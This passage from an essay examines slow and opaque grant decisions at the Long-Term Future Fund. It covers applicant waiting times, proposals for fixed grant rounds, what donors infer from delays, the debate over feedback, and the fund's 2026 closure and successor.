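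Some invented figures show why he has a point. Suppose one fund decides nine applications in 30 days each and a tenth in 330, while another fund's ten decisions take 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 60, 100, 140 and 180 days. Both funds have a median of 30 days and a mean of 60, but on day 35 one of the first fund's applicants is still waiting, compared with four of the second's. An applicant would learn more from how much longer people still waiting on day 35 usually wait, or from the day by which 95% have an answer, than from the median and mean.

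Hepburn would rather have a hard due date. If he ran a fund, it would open to applications and donations on the same day and stop accepting both 90 days later, so that the managers had a fixed budget and a fixed pool of applicants to rank. He would set an "embarrassingly achievable" decision date. Afterwards the fund would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much it had paid out, so that applicants who missed out for lack of money would know why and might help to raise more.

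A fund manager objected in the comments that some of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed very quick answers. The manager argued that rounds would delay easy decisions and force the fund to reject good applications that took a long time to assess. Hepburn agreed that some people need money quickly, but thought separate funds should serve them. He believed that using one application form for every kind of project made it impossible to tell anyone specifically what to expect.

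Running a reliable grant round also costs money. Hepburn praised Lightspeed Grants for announcing a clear date and handling its delays well. Habryka, who ran it, replied that the round had cost $20,000 for each of five evaluators plus about eight months of staff time, and that he would want around $500,000 a year to run such rounds again.

Applicants can also set their own deadline. Hepburn says that if he ever applied again, he would pick a date and withdraw the next day if he had heard nothing. That would end the uncertainty, but also any chance of a late grant. Applicants could keep that chance by leaving the application open and planning as if the answer were no, though they would probably still worry.

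### What a second donor infers from silence

Other donors also have to interpret a delay, as the one who hesitated over AISS did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much depends on what they think of the fund's finances:

*P(doubts | delay) = P(doubts) × P(delay | doubts) ÷ P(delay)*

Suppose a donor who has not yet heard of any delay thinks there is a 30% chance that the fund has serious doubts about the project. This figure is invented.

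| What the donor believes about the fund | Chance of a long delay if it has doubts | Chance of a long delay if it has none | Chance of doubts, given the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has plenty of money | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| It is short of money | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| It is short of money but rejects weak applications promptly | 20% | 50% | 15% |

In the first case, the delay is a serious warning. In the second, the donor learns almost nothing from it, because good applications get stuck about as often as doubtful ones. In the third, which is Hepburn's own reading, a long wait is mildly good news. Relying too heavily on that reading for 2023 would be a mistake, because overwork could have delayed a doubtful application as easily as a good one that year.

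Fund managers sometimes had doubts that outsiders couldn't see. In the LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues mention cases where managers turned down projects that had looked good, often because of surprising private information. Outsiders had few ways of telling such cases from a cash shortage. When Bergal announced in August 2023 that she was stepping down as chair, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund operated. Yet other donors relied on its judgement. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* names the LTFF as one of two funds whose recommendations had guided that donor fund since 2023.

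Hepburn describes a similar misreading among applicants. A funder rejects project A because a better version might come along. The founder of project B, which would be better, hears that A couldn't get money, concludes that funders don't want this kind of work, and never applies.

### Messages the fund could have sent

The easiest message to send is a general one saying that the fund is short of money and that some applications it would normally finance are on hold. The fund can send it to everyone in one email, without judging any applicant. This message would have put AISS's donor in the second row of the table instead of the first.

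Giving a date is harder, because somebody has to meet it. When funding is short, the decision may depend on donations that haven't arrived, so the fund might only be able to promise an update by a certain day. The applicant would still know when to expect news and when it's reasonable to send a reminder.

The fund could also tell an applicant that their project is above the normal bar but that there is no money for it yet. The LTFF chose which grants to hold by their ratings, so it had already assessed them. If 100 applicants were waiting, emailing them at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. The larger drawback is that the fund would give up some freedom to change its mind. The message would also be partly bad news for applicants, since the LTFF held the lowest-rated of the grants it wanted to make.

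Finally, the fund could let the applicant show that message to other donors. Some donors would write to ask how strong the endorsement was, and the fund's reputation would suffer if the project turned out badly. But another donor might pay for a grant that the fund couldn't afford.

These messages only work if every applicant gets an answer. If the fund told half its applicants that they were above the bar, the other half would soon infer that they were below it.

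### Feedback on quality and news about status

The best-known argument against telling applicants more comes from *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Zhang, 2022). Zhang argues that quick comments rarely improve an applicant's plans, and can do harm if the applicant takes them too seriously because they come from a funder. Improving a plan substantially takes careful attention and several calls, and even then seldom turns a rejected project into an excellent one. Grantmakers could use that time to make more grants or make them sooner. He adds that most serious applications that fail do so because of the applicant or their fit with the project, which is awkward to explain by email.

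Commenters suggested that managers could just tick a box giving the reason for a rejection, such as that the application was confusing. One person replied that typing a reason is quick but wording it so that it insults nobody takes longer. An applicant who had spent about 50 hours on proposals and been rejected four times without feedback answered that a reason might have stopped him from applying again, which would also have saved the managers time.

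Linsefors (2023) writes in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* that she once assumed anyone who makes a decision can easily write down why. After handling applications herself, including for one hire at AISS, she found this true only when everyone above a fixed bar gets in. When there is a fixed number of places, most people fail because they didn't stand out, and a manager may pass over someone because of a vague bad impression that another manager wouldn't share. For those cases she recommends general feedback on how strong the competition was.

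Her distinction raises a problem for Hepburn's plan. His rounds would make the decision date easier to keep, but they would also make individual feedback harder to give because they would rank applicants against one another. The LTFF's shortage of money had a similar effect, since projects that had met a standard were now competing for the money that came in.

The founder of an effective altruism group in Romania replied to Zhang in *Grantmakers should give more feedback*. The founder wrote that the argument about time rules out long feedback, but doesn't justify the EA Infrastructure Fund's practice of giving none by default and a single sentence on request. A commenter described an alternative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had told them that their application was not near the top of those rejected, so they would get no detailed comments. This took no extra work because the fund ranked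 its applicants anyway. The commenter dropped the project and thought that was the right decision.

Nearly all of this debate is about what was wrong with an application and how to improve it. Hepburn, however, was asking about the status of his application, including what was holding it up and when he would hear. A funder can write "We have run short of money and will write again by 15 September" without criticising anyone or needing a follow-up call. Zhang's points about time and tact are therefore weak objections to sending such a message.

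His worry about people taking a funder's words too seriously does apply to telling applicants that their project is above the bar. An applicant might turn down a job or keep paying staff because of it, then receive no grant. The fund could reduce that risk by stating the odds and telling applicants not to spend the money yet. But applicants who hear nothing also make plans, based on worse information.

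### The question session of September 2023

A month after AISS closed, the LTFF's managers took public questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). Asked about delays, Zhang said the median was about a month and the average about two, which he called "obviously very bad". The shortage was making the delays worse, because trying to refer the held applications to other funders took time and he was prioritising fundraising and public communication over replying to applicants.

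A critic pointed out that the website still carried a promise of an answer within eight weeks. Zhang apologised and said he would fix it. Parikh thought the criticism was partly unfair, because he had heard similar complaints about other funders and the LTFF had assessed more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff. Someone who had raised money for ordinary charities guessed that 80% of institutional funders took longer than two months.

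Parikh and Zhang agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations, but Parikh doubted this would have increased its impact by more than 10%. But even a 1% gain would have been worth about $100,000 a year, since the LTFF paid out about $10 million in 2022. That is close to the total of its two listed grants to Hepburn.

One participant proposed that the fund publish a list of the applications it would have funded if it had had the money, with their scores. Someone replied with an anonymised description of a fictional project as a possible format. The participant wanted real projects, so that donors could pay for them directly, relying on the LTFF's endorsement. The exchange ended without a commitment. If the applicants had consented, such a list would have answered the question AISS's donor was asking.

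### What changed afterwards

That autumn, the fund reworded its application form to describe response times as aims, warn that it was failing to meet them, and urge people with urgent needs to apply elsewhere as well. Its funding bar peaked around September 2023 and had fallen to roughly its early 2023 level by spring 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the comments on the Romanian founder's post, Zhang gave rough 2023 figures of 911 applications and 196 grants. One prospective applicant had guessed a success rate ten times lower than these imply. Zhang also mentioned a new dashboard for communicating with grantees.

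The LTFF later returned to grant rounds, the first of which closed on 15 February 2025. *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) said the next round would probably be in the following quarter, but gave no firm date. Applicants had a deadline again but still lacked the predictable calendar Hepburn wanted.

EA Funds also gave advance notice of a two-month pause around its merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. Applications sent after 9 May would not be "processed" until at least 1 August. A commenter on *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July* took this to mean that only checks and payments would stop, while evaluation continued. A notice with exact dates can still confuse people if it doesn't make clear which work will stop.

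### The closure of the LTFF and its successor

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure on 11 August 2026. The EA Forum's reference page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the launch of the LTFF's successor. In the closing announcement, Parikh explained that he and the other managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many more funders now supported AI safety than in 2017. Some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, had also been legally awkward for CEA. He did not list slow responses among the reasons. The new team got a new name because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

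About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and other projects under the old managers' oversight, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. The platform uses the same method as the round in which Tallinn supported AISS, with rounds planned roughly every three months. The other $0.9 million or so was for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh promised that people with live LTFF applications would get an answer either way, and that the fund would tell them directly if it passed their application to someone else. Hepburn had asked for this kind of status update three years earlier.

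The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team and mostly makes grants below $150,000. It takes applications at any time, so it has not adopted Hepburn's rounds. In the fund's launch post, EA Funds called quick and reliable responses a top priority but declined to give numbers until it was confident in them. It warned that answers would be slower in the first few months and promised an update on its metrics in a first quarterly report before the end of 2026.
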